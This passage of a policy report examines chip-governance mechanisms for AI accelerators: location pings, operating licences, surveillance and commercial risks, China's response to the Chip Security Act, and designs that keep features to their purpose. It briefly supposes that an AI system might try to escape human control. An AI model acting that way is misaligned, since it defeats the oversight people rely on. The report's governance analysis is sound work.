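| Melitopol tractors, 2022 | One witness, and one manufacturer's confirmation | Deter theft | Same, against an army | Reportedly the dealer | No known change |
| Starlink, 2022 | Crimea limit acknowledged, Kherson order disputed | Manage coverage by area | Limit Ukrainian attacks | Musk | Kept using it |
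| Starlink whitelist, February 2026 | Official | Block Russian use | Same | Ukraine and SpaceX | Ukraine registered its terminals |
| Starshield, October 2026 | Limits well attested, order disputed | Speed limits were meant for Russian drones | Limit Ukrainian drones | White House or Musk | Sought alternatives |
| Microsoft and the ICC, 2025 | Disconnection acknowledged, details disputed | Manage accounts | Followed US sanctions | Disputed | Switched supplier |
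| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | Confirmed | Manage accounts | Followed EU sanctions | Microsoft | Sued, and used another supplier meanwhile |
| GPS, until 2000 | Official | National security | Same | US government | Unclear |
| HIMARS, 2022 | Unconfirmed report | Prevent long-range strikes | Same | US government | Kept using them |
| ASML and TSMC | Anonymous reports | Keep machines from an invader | Never used | Nobody yet | No known change |

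The purpose shifted in four of the eight cases in which someone reportedly used the control. All four involve an online service whose supplier could change the terms at any time. This rate may not hold for exported equipment in general, because people hear about a remote control mostly when somebody objects to it, and miss quiet uses that stayed within their purpose. But the cases do show that a shift can happen within months. SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a speed limit against Russia's drones in February 2026, and by October Ukraine's drones were losing their connections.

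It is often hard to tell whether a company or a government made the decision. The US government controlled GPS and, reportedly, the HIMARS change. In most of the other cases, company staff or a dealer reportedly operated the control, although the court's own staff may have disconnected Khan. But a government's sanctions led to both of Microsoft's disputes, and Ukraine's government asked for the whitelist. Musk's decisions in 2022 are the clearest examples in the table of a company acting for its own reasons. When a company and a government can each blame the other, the customer has trouble holding anyone responsible. A chip buyer would face the same problem if Nvidia held the keys and the Commerce Department wrote the rules.

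Whether customers left depended mostly on what else they could buy. The ICC chose different office software about five months after the first reports. Ukraine found out in 2022 that Starlink could fail it in battle, according to the Reuters account, and was still relying on it four years later. AI chip buyers are probably somewhere in between. Chinese chips exist and are improving, but a buyer whose software is built around Nvidia's products can't switch quickly.

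### Where AI chips differ

A Starlink terminal stops working when it loses satellite service, and a fighter jet deteriorates without spare parts. An AI chip in a data centre can keep calculating without a satellite or a visiting mechanic, and its owner can disconnect it from the internet. Chipmakers therefore have less control over products they have sold than SpaceX or the Pentagon has. An expiring operating licence would give them that control by making the chip depend on renewals it would not otherwise need. A buyer has reason to object to this more strongly than a Starlink customer, who always knew they were paying for a service.

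The Pentagon gave HIMARS launchers to one government, and the Starlink whitelist covered one country whose authorities could identify their own terminals. Outside the few largest companies, AI chips have many owners in many countries, some of whom resell, so it is harder to restrict one owner without harming others. Many more customers would also notice a restriction. If the issuer refused a renewal in Johor, data centre operators in Frankfurt and Riyadh would wonder whether their renewals could be refused too.

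Chips also have short lives, so a buyer who felt cheated could take its next order elsewhere fairly soon. The supplier could drop an unpopular feature much faster than the US government could replace its GPS satellites. But a short life also gives the owner of a disabled chip a reason to attack the lock quickly. The tractor thieves sought consultants to unlock machines worth nearly $5 million, and the Johor company's 10,000 chips would cost about 60 times as much.

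## Surveillance and commercial enforcement

A chip feature can give someone power over the chip's owner even if it cannot stop the chip. Whoever runs a location check learns where the owner's chips are, and after a few months of checks can infer a good deal about the owner's business. A government could use this information for surveillance, while a chipmaker could use it to enforce contracts or sell more chips.

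### What each signal reveals

Companies already track their own chips. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet does so across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This raises few privacy concerns because the company collecting the data owns the chips. The table applies to cases where someone other than the owner receives the signals.

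| Signal | What the recipient learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pings | Rough location, when the chip first came online and when it went silent | Which building it is in, who uses it and for what |
| Registry entry | Chip model, buyer, approved address and the size of the buyer's stock | Whether the chips are running |
| Firmware report | Firmware version, and whether anyone has altered it | Location and workload |
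| Workload log | Hours of use, power draw, traffic between chips and often whether they are training a model | The model itself and its training data |

Firmware reports look harmless, but a list of chips with outdated firmware is also a list of chips with known security flaws.

Workload logs reveal the most. O'Gara and colleagues match each type of traffic to a likely activity. Heavy traffic between chips suggests the chips are training or running one model together, while traffic between a chip and its server can come from saving copies of a half-trained model. Frontier training also stands out because it runs a very large number of chips steadily at their peak.

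The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill of that name, argues that a power record alone could reveal a company's training schedule, and that chipmakers already collect far more invasive data than pings would provide. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports that comparison. The customer installs a small program on each server to send Nvidia data on the server, its chips and their network connections. The service can show how busy the chips at each site are and chart their past power use, errors and downtime. The program can't change a chip's settings, and Nvidia says it collects only data about the machines.

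### Finding a data centre from its pings

Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur buys 24,000 H100s for a new data centre and keeps the site secret. The supplier knows each chip's identity and buyer, and trusted servers ping every chip once a week. On 1 March, 2,000 of the chips respond for the first time. Another 2,000 start responding each week until 17 May.

The chip count indicates the size of the site. The data centre needs about 24 megawatts, at roughly one kilowatt per H100 including the site's other equipment. The chips cost about $720 million, and at full speed they could exceed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about five days.

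The dates of the chips' first replies show the pace of installation. By 15 March, 6,000 chips have replied. Anyone who assumes installation will continue at the same pace can predict, nine weeks ahead, that the last chips will come online on 17 May.

The pings also give a rough location. If they place all the chips within 20 miles of Ipoh, about 110 miles north of Kuala Lumpur, the search area is about 1,250 square miles. A 24-megawatt site is large enough for satellites to detect reliably, and that area is unlikely to contain many new ones. If the pings were accurate only to 50 miles, as the CAIS Action Fund expects, the search area would be about six times larger.

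Without seeing what the chips compute, a competitor with these location records could offer the company's likely customers a discount before the site opened, and a foreign intelligence service would know which site to watch. Hoefer (2025) warns in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking could broadcast sensitive locations. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law worries that attackers could use a flaw in the mechanism to find chips in military and government systems. Attackers might not need a flaw in the chips if they could steal the records from whoever sends the pings.

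The CAIS Action Fund replies that companies would keep the data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That fits the 2025 drafts better than the March 2026 text, which would also require companies to report a chip that remained unresponsive. Commerce could also keep its own record of where each exported chip is. Leaving the data with companies also would not stop a chipmaker's sales staff from seeing them.

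### Whether accepted controls widen

Critics expect controls to spread to new uses once people accept them. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, gives the example of police forces that adopt facial recognition to find missing children and soon use it for mass surveillance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the Chip Security Act would order a study of stronger mechanisms, and concludes that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. That conclusion goes too far, because ordering a study would not require manufacturers to install those mechanisms.

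But some of the bill's supporters want to go further. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This returns to the plan he described in 2025, but the licensing requirement would still be new to a buyer who had accepted only tracking.

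*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could require new chips to work only if they prove their location, because an owner who can switch off the check can hide the chip.

| Step | What it requires | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Ping chips hourly instead of weekly | A new query | Whoever runs the servers |
| Group the replies by buyer to find new data centres | A new query | Whoever holds the replies and the list of buyers |
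| Supply chips only to customers who install monitoring software | A new contract term | The chipmaker |
| Ping chips in American data centres | A new rule, and software on some chips | Congress or a regulator with the authority |
| Stop a chip that does not reply | New firmware, and a rule or contract to get it installed | The chipmaker, perhaps under government orders |
| Count operations in a way the owner cannot reset | Probably new hardware | Nobody quickly |
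| Limit how many chips can work together | Probably new hardware | Nobody quickly |

The last two steps are hard because current chips lack the necessary protection. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset the counters in today's chips. Encrypting a chip's direct links to other chips is one way to control how many can connect. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the server, but would probably need extra circuits to encrypt those links. Ansari, citing a RAND analysis, writes that the existing counters could support a licensed maximum if engineers added some logic.

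More monitoring is much easier to introduce than more control. Critics' warnings about repurposing are therefore strongest when applied to monitoring, although they often focus on kill switches. Nvidia announced its fleet software as an optional service to help customers keep their chips working. Less than a year later, it made the software a requirement for foreign neoclouds, without needing new hardware or a new law. According to PC Guide, the software's estimates of a chip's location are about as accurate as those based on an internet address.

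Controls can also fail before they spread. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law recalls that in 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip's back door, and that only one commercial phone ever included the chip. Customers could buy other phones. But rejecting location checks wouldn't necessarily reduce surveillance. Hoefer would prefer Congress to monitor who buys advanced chips and how they use them, which would reveal more than a location check does.

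### When an owner can refuse

A chip can be designed to sign an answer to a verifier's request only after its owner approves. The request would include the verifier's name and the exact question, and the owner's software would display it for approval. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that chips ideally share information only with the owner's or operator's knowledge and consent.

Fleet Intelligence gives customers some of this control. They can read the program's source code and save a sample of its output to check what it collects. But the program sends data continuously, so customers agree once to the whole stream instead of deciding on each question.

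An owner who approves each request would notice if weekly pings became hourly, but couldn't see what the recipient did with the replies. In the Ipoh example, the company could have approved every reply and still revealed its plans, because the plans only become visible when someone combines thousands of replies.

Owners can realistically refuse pings only if the chip keeps working and they have another way to show that it hasn't been diverted. Rehman notes that Commerce, not the owner, would choose which of the bill's mechanisms to require. If Commerce accepted audits, a company that keeps its data centre off the internet could let an inspector in. If it accepted only pings, it couldn't distinguish a chip whose owner refused them from a smuggled one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when a chip's replies are too slow to rule out a restricted location, regulators could assume the chip is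 in one.

A university that already has all the chips it needs might tolerate that suspicion, but a cloud company that needs another 10,000 next year probably couldn't. Under the proposal in *The Closing Window*, an owner who refused would lose the use of the chip, so consent would mean little.

O'Gara and colleagues also suggest enforcing rules on the chip itself, so that it needs to share less data with regulators. This would protect the owner's secrets, but the chip would block forbidden work automatically.

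### Locks that chipmakers have already sold

Chipmakers have also restricted chips for purely commercial reasons. In 2010, Intel sold an activation code that unlocked extra memory and processing features already present in its Pentium G6950 processor. Reviewers and enthusiasts hated the idea, and Intel quickly dropped it, according to TechRadar.

Nvidia's mining limiter was closer to a chip governance feature. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. That February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with software that recognised the calculations for mining Ethereum and cut their speed by about half. The driver, the chip and its firmware checked one another to prevent owners from removing the limit. Nvidia also launched a separate line of chips for miners.

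The following month, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit on some cards. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose. Nvidia had combined a workload classifier with a throttle, as some proposals for AI chips would, and a company with far fewer resources than a state defeated it in about 15 months.

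Intel tried again with Intel On Demand, which let customers pay once or by usage to switch on specialised circuits already in their server processors. Many objected that they were paying twice for the same hardware. Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* concludes that the company has abandoned the scheme. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that Intel offered it on two generations of Xeon processors but not on the newer Xeon 6.

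Customers' dislike of Intel's schemes probably did more to end them than any regulator did. Customers could buy processors from AMD instead, an easier switch than moving away from Nvidia's AI chips.

### Enforcing a vendor's own terms

An operating licence would be much stronger than these locks, because the owner would need permission to run the chip at all, not just to use one feature. Combined with the chip's identity and a record of its owner, a licence could enforce several kinds of commercial terms.

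| Commercial aim | How the checks could enforce it | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The vendor sees gaming chips working together on AI and refuses to renew their licences | The vendor | Small developers who rely on cheaper chips |
| Resale limits | The vendor renews licences only for the original buyer, or charges the next owner | The vendor, which sells more new chips | Second-hand buyers, and owners who want to sell |
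| Paid features | The licence lists the circuits that the customer has paid to use | The vendor, and perhaps customers who need only the basic chip | Customers who need every feature |
| Market segmentation | A chip sold cheaply in one region works only there | The vendor, and buyers in the cheaper region | Buyers elsewhere who would have imported it |

Suppose a company wants to sell 1,000 used chips, each worth $10,000 to a buyer. If the vendor charges $3,000 to transfer each licence, buyers will offer about $7,000 per chip. The vendor would collect $3 million from chips it had already sold.

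O'Gara and colleagues present commercial enforcement as a benefit. Customers who break Nvidia's terms by training AI on gaming chips may also be avoiding export controls, so a vendor enforcing its own terms could help regulators. Segmentation can also help customers. For example, the mining limiter was meant to leave more cards for gamers. Vendors that profit from these features would also have more reason to maintain them.

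Vipra takes the opposite view, arguing that digital locks in other industries have trapped customers with one supplier. She thinks that because so few companies make advanced AI chips, letting them decide how customers use the chips would hurt new competitors. She also suspects that controls justified by national security could end up mainly protecting commercial interests.

Usage data could strengthen a vendor even if the vendor never refused a licence. If a cloud company's Nvidia chips dropped from 90% busy to 60%, an Nvidia salesperson might guess that the company was moving work to a rival's chips and offer a discount to stop it. Nvidia also runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs through its own DGX Cloud. If it rents these to outside customers, it could be collecting operating data from cloud companies it competes with.

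Competition law would probably catch the most obvious abuses. EU law prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, and US law prohibits a company from excluding rivals to gain or keep a monopoly. An authority could investigate if Nvidia refused renewals to customers who bought AMD chips, but it might never learn that a salesperson had used fleet data to time a discount. Cases can also take far longer than the life of a chip. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its position in processors, and the courts were still ruling on the case in 2024.

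Consumer law mainly protects people who buy for their own use. It might help a gamer whose card had a hidden limit, but a cloud company would usually have to rely on its contract. A buyer of used chips may have no contract with the vendor.

American patent law offers some protection for resale. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a case about printer cartridges, the Supreme Court ruled that a company can't use its patents to control a product after selling it. But a vendor that controls a chip's operating licence doesn't need to sue to block a resale. It can decline to renew the licence, and the new owner would have to go to court while the chips sat idle.

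## Whether export-control origins help or harm later cooperation

Supporters of starting with export control expect it to pay for features that a treaty will need later, while sceptics expect China to reject those features because they began as export controls. The best evidence comes from the summer of 2025, when Chinese regulators reacted to the Chip Security Act long before any chip had to comply with it.

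### What export control could build

The first flexHEG volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed version of the optimistic view. It starts from two sources of demand in early 2025. AI companies wanted to protect their models from theft and were already using chips with confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and lets the chip prove its configuration. The export rules that BIS issued that January would also have required certain foreign data centres to protect advanced American models even from the data centres' own employees.

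One design might satisfy both, perhaps a network card that encrypts and checks everything a server sends. At first, little more than locks, seals and cameras would protect it. Governments could then require it for sensitive data centres abroad and use it in their own, and engineers would find its flaws in daily use. Later, perhaps after an AI system had tried to escape human control, governments might agree to limit large training runs, and many data centres would already have equipment to help check compliance.

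The flexHEG team accepts that this equipment would not be entirely trustworthy, because no international body would have watched its manufacture. It would be a stopgap while rival states reviewed the design.

Starting with export controls would build trust in the wrong places, because the first users would be data centres in partly restricted countries such as Malaysia, and Chinese engineers would have little experience of the equipment when the treaty talks began. In May 2025, a month after the flexHEG volume came out, BIS also announced that it would rescind the export rules that would have created demand for the equipment. The Chip Security Act could replace part of that demand, but it deals with smuggling and would do little to protect models.

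The bill does seem to have led to working technology. Nvidia announced its location software seven months after lawmakers introduced the bill, and made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds three days before the last senator agreed to attach the bill to the defence package. Nvidia may also have had commercial reasons.

Export law could also lead chipmakers to fund harder research. Burga notes that a 2018 law lets BIS attach conditions to export licences, and suggests first requiring features that already work, while giving chipmakers longer to develop the rest. A company that needs a feature to keep selling abroad has a better reason to fund it than one waiting for a treaty that may never come.

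The strongest argument that export-control origins help later cooperation is Rehman's, that a record of where exported chips went would help to verify a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements supports this, since seven include a registry of chip locations, while four include verification mechanisms inside the chip and three include firmware licences. If inspectors track all new chips once an agreement starts, they need to search for hidden ones only at the beginning, and each earlier year of recorded sales makes that search smaller. Inspectors can also check a registry entry by visiting the address and counting the chips, without relying on data from the chips themselves.

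### China and the H20

Sceptics reply that verification evidence is useful only if the other side believes it. Beijing would have to rely on signals from a feature Washington had required in order to keep chips away from China.

The first test of this involved the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May, and four representatives introduced a House version on 15 May, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* In July the administration let H20 sales resume, and its AI Action Plan proposed using location features to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

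On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 and submit evidence. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had been exposed, that American lawmakers wanted tracking features on exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not name the experts or cite any test of its own.

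The summons was not a penalty, and the likely fines were small, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company. The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed a review by the same regulator after about seven weeks, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using Micron's products.

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips have no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". That statement did not deny that Nvidia could locate its chips, and by December the company had announced location software. The Chinese regulator had shown no evidence of a back door in the H20, but it was right about where American policy was heading.

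On 1 August a commentary demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found that it had appeared only on one social media account of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, under the name of a young editor. The group describes it as an attack-dog tactic. The commentary is therefore weak evidence of what China's leaders thought, although many news organisations presented it as the newspaper's verdict.

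The Chinese government's private messages to companies are better evidence. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The next day DW reported, citing unnamed sources, that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were in the shipments, not the chips, but the report gave Chinese buyers a concrete reason to be suspicious.

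In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of a much faster chip, the H200, to China case by case. This time Beijing held purchases back. In July it planned to let a few companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers if they could explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). The plan covered about 200,000 chips, less than half of what companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowances outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

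The dispute could return if the Chip Security Act passes. The March 2026 text applies to covered chips exported to any foreign country, and the H200 is powerful enough to be covered. Read literally, the text would make Commerce require a security mechanism even on H200s that it allows ByteDance to import. American officials also have a reason to want one on chips in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that the H200 licences require sellers to document who uses the chips, but that once the chips are in China, buyers can redirect them or hide behind shell companies.

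Beijing will also see the bill alongside a measure hostile to China. The same defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. In July, a Chinese embassy spokesperson responded to the package by accusing Washington of "weaponising" trade and technology, Chow reports.

### How far the Clipper chip comparison goes

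On 5 August 2025, five days after the summons, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. It accepted monitoring software that customers choose to use, but said hardware controls would create a permanent weakness. Its main historical example was the Clipper chip.

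The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls that police could still decrypt. The National Security Agency designed it and kept the encryption method secret. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy split in two, half at the Treasury and half at a Commerce Department agency. During a call, the chip sent an extra block of data containing the call's encrypted key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key, and listen.

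The receiving chip checked the extra block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that a caller could try random blocks until one passed, and the call would then go ahead with encryption the police couldn't open. This flaw let customers escape surveillance but did not expose their calls to criminals. Clipper's larger commercial problem was that customers didn't want a phone whose keys the government held.

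| | Clipper | Location ping | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the important secret | Two US agencies | The chip itself | The licence issuer |
| What the secret allows | Listening to the customer's calls | Signing replies as that chip | Keeping the chip running |
| What the customer can check | Very little | Every request and reply | That a licence is genuine |

The comparison is weak for location pings. The server needs only the chip's public key, nobody gets a key to the owner's data, and the owner can time the same exchange and calculate the same distance. The comparison is much stronger for operating licences, because an outsider keeps a secret that the customer's machine depends on. However, refusing a licence stops the customer's work without exposing it.

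Clipper's customers couldn't inspect its encryption method, and Nvidia's customers similarly can't inspect all of its firmware to confirm that a location check does nothing else. Ma and Wu's *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (2025), an article in the state-run Global Times, cited Nvidia's own post on this history as evidence that American agencies had put back doors in hardware before.

### Three explanations for China's conduct

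China may have acted out of fear of American control, to protect its own chipmakers, to gain an advantage in trade talks, or for all three reasons.

Fear of back doors explains why the August 2025 notices were strictest about government and security work. It also fits the Ministry of State Security's warning, published ten days before the summons, that manufacturers might be able to control foreign chips remotely. But in October 2026 a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). A buyer who seriously expected a back door would presumably avoid the chips, unless it planned to keep them off the internet. One university's order is also weak evidence of what the security ministries believe.

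Protecting Chinese chipmakers explains the 2026 import rules better than concern about safety does. Making a company justify not buying a Chinese chip serves industrial policy, but it doesn't help the government judge whether the American chip is safe. American officials had also given China a motive for protecting its chipmakers. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after two cabinet members called it a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's incentives are mixed, since it restricts chip purchases while working to acquire American technology.

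The main evidence that the summons was a bargaining move is its timing. Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia* that it came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the United States allowed H20 sales again. But officials and companies were negotiating about chips for most of that year, so almost any date would have fallen near a meeting.

Future events could help to separate the motives.

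| Event | If fear of control matters most | If Chinese chipmakers matter most | If bargaining matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia opens its firmware to Chinese auditors, who find nothing | Beijing approves more purchases | Little changes | Little changes without a concession from Washington |
| Chinese chips match the H200 | Beijing still judges foreign chips on security | Beijing stops approving the H200 | Beijing keeps approvals as something to trade |
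| The US requires location checks on H200s sold to China | Beijing rejects those chips | Beijing accepts them until Chinese chips are good enough | Beijing asks for something in return |

The evidence up to December 2026 best fits the explanation that China is mainly protecting its chipmakers, with genuine caution about government systems. That weakens the claim that location checks caused the dispute. The Micron decision showed that China was willing to exclude American chips on security grounds two years before the Chip Security Act was introduced.

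But an insincere objection can still make later cooperation harder. The bill let Chinese regulators in 2025 quote American lawmakers instead of producing a test result. A Chinese official who later wanted to accept chip verification in a treaty would have to answer the same quotations at home.

### What Chinese experts ask for

In 2025, several Chinese experts complained that they had no way to check the H20. Liu Xinran, a security researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said publicly that Nvidia keeps most of the design confidential and much of the firmware closed, which makes it hard to check quickly for a back door. Ma and Wu also interviewed Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, who thought a back door would be easier to hide in drivers than in hardware, because Nvidia updates drivers regularly and nobody can fully check every release. Zhou added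 that American intelligence agencies might insert a back door without Nvidia's help.

Some also described what would satisfy them. Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges* reports that Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences said building trust would take technical audits, code reviews or third-party verification. Guo Tao, an AI expert, suggested that Nvidia might open its documents to outside auditors or win the endorsement of an international authority. Both were discussing a commercial sale and did not speak for the government on treaties. Still, they asked for much the same things as the flexHEG designers, who want an open design that each side can inspect. Some Chinese researchers are also working on treaty verification with Western colleagues, as in November's US-China study.

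### Countries caught in between

Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states would be subject to the export system long before anyone negotiated a treaty. They could also host verification of the treaty itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of building a data centre in a neutral country, where both sides could rerun samples of AI work to check a developer's declarations.

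Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that American checks could turn data centres in Europe and Southeast Asia into something like a US "enclave". Under a draft BIS rule, even a research institute buying fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips might have had to let American regulators trace them. Larger buyers might have had to disclose their customers and admit American inspectors, without any right to inspect in return. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026. As a Chinese university, Fudan has reasons to warn other countries about American chips, but some European governments and institutions have independently developed similar worries about American software.

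Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that successive American administrations have treated chips as a prize to withhold or trade, which leaves partner countries unable to plan. A Malaysian cloud company that passed every location check for three years and then lost its supply over a tariff dispute would conclude that passing had gained it nothing. If passing reliably brought faster deliveries, the same company might become the most convincing advocate for using the checks more widely.

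### Reducing the distrust

Publishing the design would answer Liu's complaint most directly. The flexHEG team suggests persuading companies to publish the source code of existing security components, including a processor inside Nvidia's chips that manages the rest of the chip. Zhou's complaint about updates would still apply, so outsiders would also need a way to check each new release.

The United States could also accept at home the checks that the Chip Security Act applies only to chips that go abroad. If Congress required the same location checks for large clusters in Texas and let a Singaporean agency run some of the verification servers, foreign governments would have less reason to see the checks as a punishment. Domestic checks would give BIS almost no help with enforcement, because smugglers are not bringing chips into the United States. Congress would have to want the treaty enough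 to put this burden on American companies.

Renaming an export-control mechanism would help only if the mechanism changed too. Few Chinese engineers would trust an "international" location service that used Nvidia's keys and reported to the Commerce Department. A treaty body could instead install its own devices. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes verification-only hardware in data centres, together with a data centre that both sides have checked, and estimates that this could be possible within a few years of serious effort. The export-control system would then contribute little equipment, so reusing it would save less than supporters of export controls hope.

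Foreign governments could take part from the start. Under the March 2026 text, Commerce must write its reporting rule "in robust consultation with the public", and foreign companies and governments can comment on American rules. Commerce could go further and let Malaysia run the trusted server for chips in Malaysia, with both governments receiving the results. A corrupt official could then warn a smuggler that a chip had failed its check, but Malaysian engineers would know exactly what the server sent to the chips and what they sent back.

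It wouldn't make sense for China to join a system built to catch chips being sent there. But Chinese engineers could help test a separate prototype, in a laboratory that neither the US nor the Chinese government controls, while the export system is still new. By the time Commerce requires the first mechanisms, Nvidia, its customers and BIS will have settled many of the details, and foreign engineers will find them much harder to change.

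## Design choices that hold a feature to its purpose

Engineers will settle early how easily a feature can be repurposed later. A Malaysian buyer who fears that a location check will become a kill switch can ask for a promise that it won't, but the officials who make the promise may leave office before the chips wear out. Engineers can give a firmer assurance by leaving out the parts that a new use would need. Most such omissions also make the feature less useful to a treaty body with a good reason to reuse it.

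### Fixed logic and built-in expiry

Petrie's off-switch, the design with thousands of security blocks, provides no way to change the blocks' rules or the public key that licences must match. The factory prints that key into the silicon. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into fuses afterwards, when someone could more easily load the wrong one, by accident or on purpose. The licence issuer can still refuse renewals for new reasons.

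An auditor could check the blocks by taking apart a random sample of chips, photographing them, and comparing the circuits and the printed key with the design. Random number generators are harder to check, so Petrie suggests including some blocks that count licences instead.

Because nobody can repair the blocks, Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. Each block of that type shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each monthly licence reveals 50 of them. After five years an attacker would know about half the bits but still have to guess around 25 for each new licence. At one guess per second, trying every combination would take about a year. Fixed keys would also prevent five governments from taking over from Nvidia, unless the factory had included their keys from the start.

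A related idea is to make a power over the chip expire on a date set at manufacture. The closest mechanism in Petrie's paper is a block that counts licences by blowing a tiny fuse for each one. With daily licences, its 2,000 fuses would last about five and a half years. The chip would then presumably stop working permanently, because it could not accept another licence. To protect the owner, engineers would have to make the block stop checking for licences once the last fuse blew.

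If a chip ran without licences once its fuses were used up, smugglers would have a reason to blow the fuses early. The issuer could also postpone the expiry of the restriction by lengthening each licence, since 2,000 monthly licences would last 167 years. The circuit would therefore have to fix the length of each licence or contain a clock that nobody can reset. An auditor could test the expiry by feeding licences to a sample chip until its fuses ran out. A treaty would lose control of old chips, but this matters less once newer chips have displaced them.

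### Coarse answers

For export control, BIS only needs to know that a chip isn't in China, not which Malaysian town it is in. If a server in Singapore pings a chip in Johor and the reply arrives 1 millisecond later, the speed of light in fibre puts the chip within 100 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip could delay its reply until the measurement only just confirms that it is in the permitted region. If the Johor chip waited until 12 milliseconds had passed, even the stricter speed-of-light test would put it within 1,800 km of the server. The chip would still pass, but the measurement would no longer distinguish Johor from Bangkok or Jakarta. The chip would have to answer only one server, because anyone who combined its replies to servers in several cities could narrow down its location.

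The chip could also do the timing itself. It would ping the server without identifying itself, calculate its distance from the server and sign a statement that it is in an allowed area. The server's operator could not single out one customer's chips to ignore, though it could refuse to answer any chip that stayed anonymous. The verifier would have to trust the chip's clock instead of its own, so an outsider would need to inspect the firmware.

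Coarse answers would not have fully hidden the data centre near Ipoh, because its chips would still have come online in batches of 2,000. To hide the batches too, the owner would have to send one signed statement for all its chips. Treaty inspectors who wanted to count the chips at a site would then learn much less.

Nvidia's fleet software also gives only coarse locations, but no physical limit prevents more precise ones. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software times messages to servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia could presumably sharpen the estimates by adding servers, without changing the chips.

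### Checks that only the owner can start

Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS asking exporters or owners to start a location ping themselves. The request goes to the owner's staff, so the chip doesn't need a channel that lets an outsider command it.

A data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, could enforce this limit physically. An outsider could check the diode without understanding the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using diodes to deliver licences to chips without letting any data out. A diode facing the other way would let signed reports out and block incoming commands. It would also rule out location pings, because the chip has to receive a challenge before it can answer.

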